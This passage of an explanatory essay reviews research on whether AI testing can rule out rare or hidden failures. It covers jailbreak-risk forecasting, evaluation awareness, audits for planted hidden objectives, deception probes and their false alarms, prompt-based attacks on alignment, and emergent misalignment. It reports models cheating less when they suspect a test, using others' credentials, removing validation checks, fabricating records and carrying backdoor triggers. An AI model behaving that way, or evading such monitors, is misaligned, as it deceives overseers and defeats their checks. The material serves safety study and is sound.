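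Liu and colleagues' method does not change the model. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished answers by signs of how they are likely to turn out. Suppose 98 of 100 answers look harmless and two look risky. The method can continue 50 copies from each group but still weight the harmless group at 98% of the total and the risky group at 2%. This devotes more computation to the risky answers while keeping the estimate correct on average.

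Given one story prompt, a small model wrote something toxic about 1.2 times in 100,000. With the best settings for their estimation method, Liu and colleagues came within a few per cent of this rate by averaging 40 runs. But the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could be far off. By their own measure, the method with those settings was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

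The method can also give accurate estimates when the definition of harm changes after sampling, which may be a more important advantage. When Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of "toxic" and rescored the same samples, three of the four variants of their method stayed within about 2% of the reference value, while their implementation of Angell and colleagues' approach was off by 58%. A model altered to produce one kind of harm rarely produces others. A developer who learns of a new kind of harm could instead rescore old samples from the unaltered model, but only for the prompts already tried.

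*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". The experiments on harmful answers mostly use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and single prompts rather than conversations. They also depend on the judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

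### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each test prompt produces a given bad behaviour, even if the prompt has not produced it yet. They then look at how the highest of these chances grows as the number of prompts increases.

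Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but the estimated probabilities would already show the risk rising with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit such a trend to the ten riskiest test prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

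They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, because this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

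Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test, and they drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. A day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates similarly and predicted the worst case among unseen prompts well. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of something in the test set.

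Forecasts like these should work best when risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next, as it seems to with ordinary attempts to get round a refusal. But if a model behaves perfectly except when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain password, prompts without it would show no rise in risk from which to predict the failure, and the forecast would wrongly suggest that the model is safe.

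### Mistake bounds

All these estimates depend on where the inputs come from. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, offers guarantees that hold whatever the source of the inputs. In this setting, a learner answers questions one at a time and sees the right answer after each.

In the earlier example, a system learns the highest safe dose of a drug. If that dose is a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 1,000, there are 1,001 possible limits. For each dose it receives, the system answers "safe" or "unsafe" according to the majority of the limits still possible. Each wrong answer rules out at least half of them. The system therefore has a mistake bound of nine, meaning that it makes at most nine mistakes however many doses it receives, even if an adversary chooses them.

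The guarantee is strong but has serious limitations. It requires someone to supply the right answer every time. It also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so the ninth could come after ten years, and any of them could kill a patient. And if the dose limit can be any number, not just a whole one, an adversary can force mistakes forever by continuing to ask about doses in the range that remains uncertain. Random inputs are much easier to handle than chosen ones. In the earlier version of this problem, 299 random examples were enough for an error rate of at most 1%.

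The Littlestone dimension of a set of possible rules is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is nine for the whole-number doses and 1,024 for the set of all yes/no policies on 1,024 inputs, which also has a VC dimension of 1,024.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this idea to language models. In their framework, the possible rules are the safe responses, and the model makes a mistake when a token departs from the safest one. They rely on a proof by Manurangsi and Rubinstein that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people who don't know the safe responses can't predict how many mistakes a model will make. They consider it good news that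 attackers face the same difficulty, and call this "safety symmetry".

The hardness proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Like the hardness results for verification, it concerns only the worst case, and a real model's safe responses may not be a worst case. The dimension is also easy to bound from above, because it never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With a million safe responses, it is at most 19. And the dimension describes the best possible learner against the worst possible adversary, so it doesn't show how often a particular model will go wrong.

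Their demonstration also measures closeness to one preferred wording rather than safety. They asked GPT-4o a question whose preferred answer is 13 tokens long and took 13 as the mistake bound for that answer. But an adversary can force 13 mistakes only if the set contains at least 2^13, or 8,192, different responses. GPT-4o gave a longer answer in different words, which they also judged safe. If every departure from the preferred wording counted as a mistake, that answer would have had many.

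The reassurance about attackers is even weaker. In another example, Spelda and Stritecky put a false hint in the prompt, and the model repeated the falsehood. They accept that such attacks are possible when the attacker knows the safe response, and suggest keeping safe responses private. But an attacker doesn't need to know the safe response or predict the number of mistakes. The attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can find it by trying prompts and reading the answers.

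## Can a model pass every test and still misbehave later?

The 3/n bound and the other estimates from testing apply to deployment only if a model behaves there as it does in tests. Arvan argues that nobody can know this in advance. He makes the argument briefly in a Scientific American article and in full in his paper *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands*, in the journal AI & Society.

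### Arvan's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what function a model has learned from its outputs and its network activity in the cases they observe.
2. Those cases are always a tiny part of the situations the model could meet. For example, no test has given a model real power over humanity.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well. They differ from it only after some later time or under some condition that hasn't yet occurred.
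4. Researchers therefore can't establish that the model has learned the aligned function until it is too late.

Arvan compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. The date has passed, but the comparison works the same way with any later date.

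He then makes the stronger claim that misalignment is always far more likely than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect, because there are so many more misaligned functions than aligned ones.

### Goodman's riddle

The third step comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed his "new riddle of induction" in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is green, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2030, and Goodman asked what justifies expecting them to stay green.

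Goodman argued that we can't justify preferring "green" to "grue" by calling it simpler, because simplicity depends on the language. "Green" is simpler in English because its definition doesn't mention a date. But we could also define a word "bleen", for things that are blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define a green emerald as one that is grue until 2030 and bleen from then on, so for them "green" is the word that needs a date. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson responds that if we choose basic concepts that don't fit the world, we should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions, though he doesn't claim that this solves the riddle.

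A neural network's design and training make some functions much easier to learn than others, so the choice of language is not arbitrary for a network. But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people find green things similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, whereas deep networks respond partly to features that people can't understand. A rule that looks as contrived as "grue" to a developer might therefore be natural for a network. This supports Arvan's third step better than the number of rival functions does.

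### What follows if good and bad rules fit equally well

The same argument applies to everything people learn from experience. A bridge that has stood for 50 years fits both the rule "it holds" and the rule "it holds until next Tuesday". The record of a medicine that has been safe so far, or of a friend who has always been honest, is also consistent with a later change. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that logic alone doesn't force any relationship between the data we have seen and the data we haven't, so every inference from one to the other needs an assumption, called an inductive bias. Arvan is right that tests alone can't make anyone certain about a model, but this limit applies to all learning from experience.

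Uncertainty doesn't make the bad rule likely. Suppose we start out 99.9% confident that a model will always tell the truth, and give the remaining 0.1% to rules under which it starts lying on some future day. Half of the 0.1% goes to the model starting to lie tomorrow, a quarter to the day after, and so on forever. There are infinitely many bad rules, but together they have a probability of only 0.1%. After ten days without a lie, the bad rules that remain have a total probability of about 0.0001%. Arvan's stronger claim fails because the number of bad rules doesn't determine their probability.

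The 99.9% was only an assumption, though. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a model would lie once it gained power should still think so after any number of tests in which it had no power, because the results would be the same either way. Confidence about conditions that tests can't reproduce requires other evidence. Engineers get it from their knowledge of steel and the records of many similar bridges, but developers know far less about how training shapes a model. A model, unlike a bridge, can also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

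Arvan proposes treating AI systems as we treat people, using police, military and social practices to encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But his argument would undermine this too. A person's record of obeying the law under threat of punishment also fits the rule "obey until next Tuesday". If experience can justify trust in deterrence, it can also justify some trust in testing.

### Where a hidden condition would have to be

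A network with finitely many weights can carry out only finitely many functions, so no given model can carry out most of Arvan's infinitely many rivals. A model with fixed weights also has no clock, so it gives the same probabilities in 2025 and 2030 if the prompt and the text around it are identical. "Until 1 January" can therefore only mean "until the input indicates that it is 1 January", and a tester can put any date in a prompt.

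The finite size of a network is not very reassuring by itself, because specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits and the weights of a large model hold trillions of bits. But training would have to make the model misbehave on that day, and there is no reason for it to favour an arbitrary date. A condition such as "when nobody is checking" is more worrying, because a capable model may learn to distinguish tests from real situations as part of learning to understand text. Training would then only have to link that distinction to the model's behaviour.

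Any such condition must be in the weights, so researchers could look for it there using interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Arvan denies that this can help. Anthropic claimed to have "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts in it, but he says his proof shows that the company did not. He argues that researchers work out what an internal pattern means by observing when it occurs, so a pattern they label "truth" might really stand for "truth until I gain power".

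This is a good objection to the labels, but not to interpretability in general. Two networks that behave differently on even one input must have different weights, and that difference exists before the condition occurs. In Agarwal's one-parameter example, reading the parameter was enough to predict every output.

Whether researchers can do anything similar for a large model is a practical question. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that we already know interpretability is possible and should ask how much is achievable, but concedes that the degree needed for safety may plausibly be out of reach. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is more pessimistic. It notes that Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority that year to sparse autoencoders, their leading tool for separating a network's activity into concepts. These are reasons to doubt current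 methods, while Arvan claims that no method could ever work.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem more carefully. An evaluation regime is a finite testing procedure that can produce only a finite set of transcripts, while an alignment hypothesis specifies how a model behaves after every possible transcript. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal, meaning anything available to the model that correlates with testing, such as the format of a prompt. This is broader than the usual sense of the term, which is that a model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested.

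The theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers observe behaviour on only a finite set of transcripts.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which behaviour depends on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses agree on every transcript in the test but disagree on some others.

It concludes that no test within that regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of each transcript is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These step probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so the testers are equally likely to see any given set of results under either one.

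The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and the proof would hold without the signal. The result is therefore similar to Yao's theorem about fixed lists of black-box tests. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit and says explicitly that good behaviour in tests doesn't imply deception.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a more useful result, that behaviour can differ between testing and deployment only as far as the model's inputs reveal which is which. Suppose half of the inputs come from tests and half from deployment, and the best possible guesser can identify an input's source 54% of the time. Then no kind of output can be more than 8 percentage points more common in deployment than in tests. If the guesser can do no better than chance, the model must behave the same way in both on average.

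Developers therefore have good reason to make tests resemble real use. But the limit applies only to averages. Suppose one deployment input in a million gives the model access to a bank's systems, and no test input does. The guesser would still be right only about half the time, yet the model could misbehave whenever it had that access.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails.

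| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are few | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The simulation ran 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting, but the tests missed the difference because they never removed the guardrails. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, but a tester who removed the guardrails would have noticed the difference within a few episodes.

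Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when a message announced a test and another when it announced deployment. The model chose the intended label every time it saw those exact messages, even with new prompts. When the messages were reworded, it chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and usually gave no valid label. It gave the deployment label in only one of the 1,440 cases where the reworded message indicated deployment.

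The experiment shows that a developer can deliberately create a model with a hidden condition, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The training data rewarded the condition directly, so the experiment doesn't answer the objection that training favours simple functions and would therefore avoid hidden conditions, although Santos-Grueiro says it does.

### How often models recognise tests

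A model can behave differently in tests only if something in its input distinguishes them from real use, and models are getting better at detecting such differences. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert behaviour, such as hiding information from a user. During one experimental training run, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the study, covert behaviour was less common when the model treated the situation as a test in its reasoning than when it did not.

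Chinese models show the same trend. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Written reasoning reveals only part of this awareness. Some system cards, the reports developers publish on new models, now include measurements of internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity suggested awareness in 6.8% of conversation turns, but the model mentioned it in only 1.1%. A further 9.4% of turns were unclear. In about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model suspected a test.

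The share seems to be rising, although the measure has changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

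These percentages depend on how well the investigator and the judge interpret internal activity, and nobody has a definitive record of when a model recognises a test. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

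A model that recognised every test would pose no problem for testers if it behaved the same way everywhere. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for Claude. As cheema complains, the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no indication of whether awareness of being tested made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal patterns associated with a model's awareness of being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of such an experiment. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and had little effect on other test results. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might be more open to misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. But it also offered another explanation.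 Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check real requests this way. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour.

An outside test of a newer model found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers only one task, and the model could have taken the added sentence as a hint about what the user wanted. Still, if a model cheats less when it believes it is being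 tested, tests will make it look safer than it is.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how the models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

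The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they presumably treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate. Some details of a case may also affect both the aim a model infers and, separately, its chance of success.

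None of these experiments shows a model hiding a long-term goal until it can act on it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. The evidence for safety has gaps too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had assessed Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as posing very low alignment risk. An essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers claim, partly because the models probably recognise the tests. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is only weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one, however many times developers repeat the test.

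### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and failed to find it.

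Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that access matters. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that described the flaws. Nobody would write such documents for an objective that arose by accident. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI auditing agent, which found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts.

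A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a particular state, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research reported that their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when they set it to flag 1% of ordinary ones. But deception may be rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The researchers considered the probe's performance insufficient as a robust defence.

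Researchers also need examples of deception to train a probe, and these usually come from models instructed or trained to deceive. A deceptive objective that arose on its own might look different inside the network. Santos-Grueiro says that internal evidence can separate two hypotheses about a model if they imply different internal states, even when they imply the same outputs, but doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably. Researchers also have to know which internal differences matter, since two equally safe models will have them.

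Even a correct alarm might not persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people won't take strong action just because a probe fired suspiciously, and that evidence from a model's internals must eventually lead to behaviour that people can understand. Audits can produce behavioural evidence. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, and the agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records.

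Tools that examine a model's internals can help with this search by showing which tests the model has recognised. Developers then know which results to distrust and which scenarios to make more realistic. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and then retesting it is less dependable. When Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6, the model mentioned tests less often, but its unstated awareness changed little.

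## Do training and steering reach behaviour that nobody listed?

Tests and audits find only some of a model's faults. Developers who train a model not to repeat the faults they found hope it will also stop doing similar things that nobody has thought of. Training often affects behaviour in new situations, but the effect can be harmful as well as helpful, and training almost never makes a bad output strictly impossible.

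### Why training makes bad outputs rare but not impossible

A language model's standard final step gives every token a probability above zero. It raises e to the power of each token's score, which always gives a positive number, and divides by the total. If one token scores 10 and another scores −10, the second is about 500 million times less likely. Training can lower the second token's score further, but only to another finite number.

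Training also has less effect on rarer outputs. Reinforcement learning penalises bad outputs that the model produces during training. If the model produces a certain bad output once in a billion tries, a run of a million tries will probably never include it, so there will be nothing to penalise.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* points out that many training methods in effect multiply the original probability of each output by a positive number that depends on its reward, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, and training makes harmful answers 10,000 times less likely relative to harmless ones. The chance of harm falls to about 1 in 90,000. A second reduction of the same size would bring it to about 1 in 900 million, but no number of such reductions would bring it to zero.

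The size of a harmful text's probability matters much more than whether it is exactly zero. Suppose the text has twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a million given the tokens before it. The whole text then has a probability of 10^-120, and a service producing 2.5 billion answers a day would take about 10^108 years on average to produce it once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of this length, so if every harmful one were this unlikely, the chance that a given answer is one of them would be at most 10^-20.

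Now suppose that only the first token has a probability of one in a million, and each of the other nineteen has a probability of 90% once the earlier ones are in place. The probability of the whole text is about 1 in 7 million. If every prompt carried this risk, the same service would produce the text more than 300 times a day. This second pattern is more realistic, because language models tend to continue a text in the way it has begun. Someone could therefore bring out the bad behaviour by putting the unlikely beginning into the prompt.

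### Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. According to their abstract, if a model has any non-zero chance of showing some behaviour, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably. The theorem itself is narrower, because it makes three assumptions:

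- The model is a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with the remaining weight.
- The ill-behaved part behaves badly on average after every possible prompt.
- The two parts are distinguishable. Each further sentence written by the ill-behaved part gives, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that this part wrote it and not the other.

A model that satisfies the assumptions predicts text much as a reader works out which of two people wrote a letter, starting with a guess and revising it after each sentence. Each bad sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part by roughly e^β, and after enough of them the model's predictions come almost entirely from that part. According to the theorem, the number of sentences needed is (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β, where ε is how close the model's average behaviour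 must come to the worst level guaranteed for the ill-behaved part.

If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.01, a prompt of about ten sentences is enough. If further training made the ill-behaved part another million times rarer, about seventeen sentences would be enough. Training that makes bad behaviour far rarer in ordinary use may therefore give little protection against someone who chooses the prompt.

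Wolf and colleagues also consider some common defences. If the developer puts an instruction to behave well at the start of every conversation, the bad prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. Generating several answers and sending the best one helps surprisingly little. With β at 2, if the developer chooses the best of 1,000 answers, the user needs only three or four more sentences in the prompt.

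They tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. They then gave the original model prompts made of the copy's sentences. Its average behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Even then, some answers showed attempts to avoid the bad behaviour.

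### How well the assumptions fit trained models

One critic thought he had found a counterexample to the theorem. His model answers "A" 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. The other 20% of the time, it answers "C" if the prompt is empty and "B" if it isn't. Only "C" is bad, so bad behaviour has a 20% chance with an empty prompt, and no other prompt can raise that chance. The critic withdrew the example when another reader pointed out that the theorem requires the ill-behaved part of a model to behave badly after every prompt, and that part of his model is harmless after any prompt that isn't empty. He still found the theorem uninformative, because if bad behaviour is always possible and a user can always supply more evidence for it, it is unsurprising that enough evidence makes it likely.

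Another example from the same discussion shows why the mixture assumption matters. A model ignores its prompt, and each sentence it writes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being bad. Bad behaviour is always possible, but no prompt can make it more likely. This model can't be a mixture of the required kind. If it contained a part with weight α that always wrote bad sentences, the chance of any number of bad sentences in a row would be at least α. But the chance is 10^-12 for two in a row and 10^-18 for three, and it eventually falls below any positive α.

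The two twenty-token texts differ in a similar way. The theorem applies when one bad step makes the next one likely, but not when each step is unlikely regardless of what came before. The probability can be non-zero in both cases.

Language models probably match the theorem's description partly. They learn from text by many authors, and to predict it well they have to infer what sort of author wrote it. But a model can ignore part of its prompt, or change its manner halfway through a text. Training can also teach it to return to good behaviour after bad text, which a model with a permanently bad part would not do. The Llama experiment is consistent with the theory, but it used a stand-in for the ill-behaved part, so it doesn't show that the real model divides this way.

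Limiting the length of prompts offers little protection if the assumptions hold. With β at 2, a limit of 5,000 sentences would protect the model only if α were below about 10^-4340. A better defence is to let the system refuse. The result about choosing the best of 1,000 answers assumes that the system must send one of them, even if all are bad. But software that can identify the best answer may also be able to detect when none is good enough, and send a fixed refusal instead.

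### What filters can and cannot remove

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* overlooks the same option in its main proposition, which concerns filters that may query the model at most q times for each prompt before choosing an output. According to the proposition, if the model still has some chance of harmful outputs after training, no such filter can push the rate of harm below a certain positive number.

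This is true of a filter that has to choose one of the model's own answers. If each of sixteen answers independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, all sixteen will be harmful about once in 230 million cases, and the filter will then have no harmless answer to choose. But the paper's definition doesn't require a filter to choose one of the model's answers, so a filter that always refuses is a counterexample, as it was to Yao's theorem.

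Another of the paper's theorems takes usefulness into account by comparing filters with an ideal one that removes every harmful output and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A filter that always refuses is far from this ideal. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then for some models no efficient black-box filter can separate harmful outputs well from harmless ones. The paper only sketches the proof. Like the cryptographic triggers discussed earlier, these models are built to defeat the filter, so the theorem doesn't show how often filters would fail on ordinary models.

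The paper also reports experiments in which simple filters chose among a model's answers to adversarial prompts.

| Model | Harmful rate, 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The paper presents these results as evidence of a "harm floor" that more filtering can't remove. The evidence for a floor is weak, since the rate for the largest model fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries and nobody tried more. The filters scored answers by keywords, and keywords also determined, without human review, which answers counted as harmful.

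If every prompt to the smallest model had the same 42% chance of a harmful answer, and the filter could recognise harm, sixteen attempts would almost always include a harmless answer. The slow decline therefore suggests that either the filter often failed to recognise harm or the model answered some prompts harmfully nearly every time. More attempts won't solve either problem. The paper suggests changing what models can represent or how they reason, and doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

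### Steering by internal activations

Wolf and colleagues also recommend methods that control a model while it runs, such as activation steering. A developer records the model's internal activations on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a list of numbers called a steering vector. Whenever the model runs, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations or subtracts it. Because the same change applies to every input, it might reach situations that the examples didn't include.

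Steering has uneven effects in practice. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for a range of behaviours. Many of the vectors still worked when the prompts differed from those used to build them, but some stopped working after reasonable changes of wording. The effect also varied a lot between inputs of the same kind, and for some behaviours it often went in the wrong direction. A vector that reduces a behaviour on average can therefore increase it in particular cases. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods on two of Google's smaller models, found that asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than any method that altered activations.

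Steering also makes models less useful. *Persona vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to suppress traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Stronger steering suppressed the traits further but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering* (2024), by several of the researchers who proved the theorem about prompts, offers an explanation. Over a moderate range, behaviour improves in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that strength. If a weak setting improves behaviour by 4 points and reduces helpfulness by 1, a setting three times as strong improves behaviour by 12 points and reduces helpfulness by 9. Light steering may therefore be worth the small loss of helpfulness, but it leaves more of the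 bad behaviour in place.

### How training spreads beyond its examples

Training changes a model's weights, so it can affect behaviour on inputs that have little to do with the training examples. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some of these effects will always be bad. A network can learn to rely on a coincidence in its examples, so one that has only seen insects among leaves may fail to recognise an insect on a bare table. Maier and colleagues conclude that some inputs will cause such failures however large models and datasets become.

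They are probably right that some will remain, but they rely partly on a counting argument, which is weak evidence of what training will produce. They accept that a model generalises correctly when the biases built into its training, such as the bias towards simple functions, match the structure of the world. How well training generalises therefore has to be measured.

The OpenAI and Apollo Research study of covert behaviour provides encouraging evidence that training can change behaviour in many situations that its examples didn't include. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against deception before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

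The testers had still thought of all these situations and decided in advance what would count as covert. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about new cases of a known fault than about kinds of fault nobody has considered. Part of the improvement may also have come from the models more often recognising that they were being tested.

Training can spread harmful behaviour just as widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, although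 the code was the same. The model seems to have learned from the apparent deception as well as the code.

A developer who tested only the trained model's code would have missed this effect. In another version of the experiment, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers mostly when the trigger was present. Even tests on the right subject would have missed the problem unless they included the trigger.

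Training meant to improve a model can have harmful side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and much less accurate. They also cite work in which training on specific good traits improved behaviour across a variety of tests. Narrow training can evidently shift broad tendencies in either direction, so developers need a way to predict which shift they will get.

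In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out alignment research, had mitigated all ten failures on a list. This could make repairs much faster once someone has found a failure, but it doesn't show whether the repairs also reach unlisted failures. To find out, someone would have to keep some known failures off the list and check whether those improved too.

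### Predicting the side effects of training

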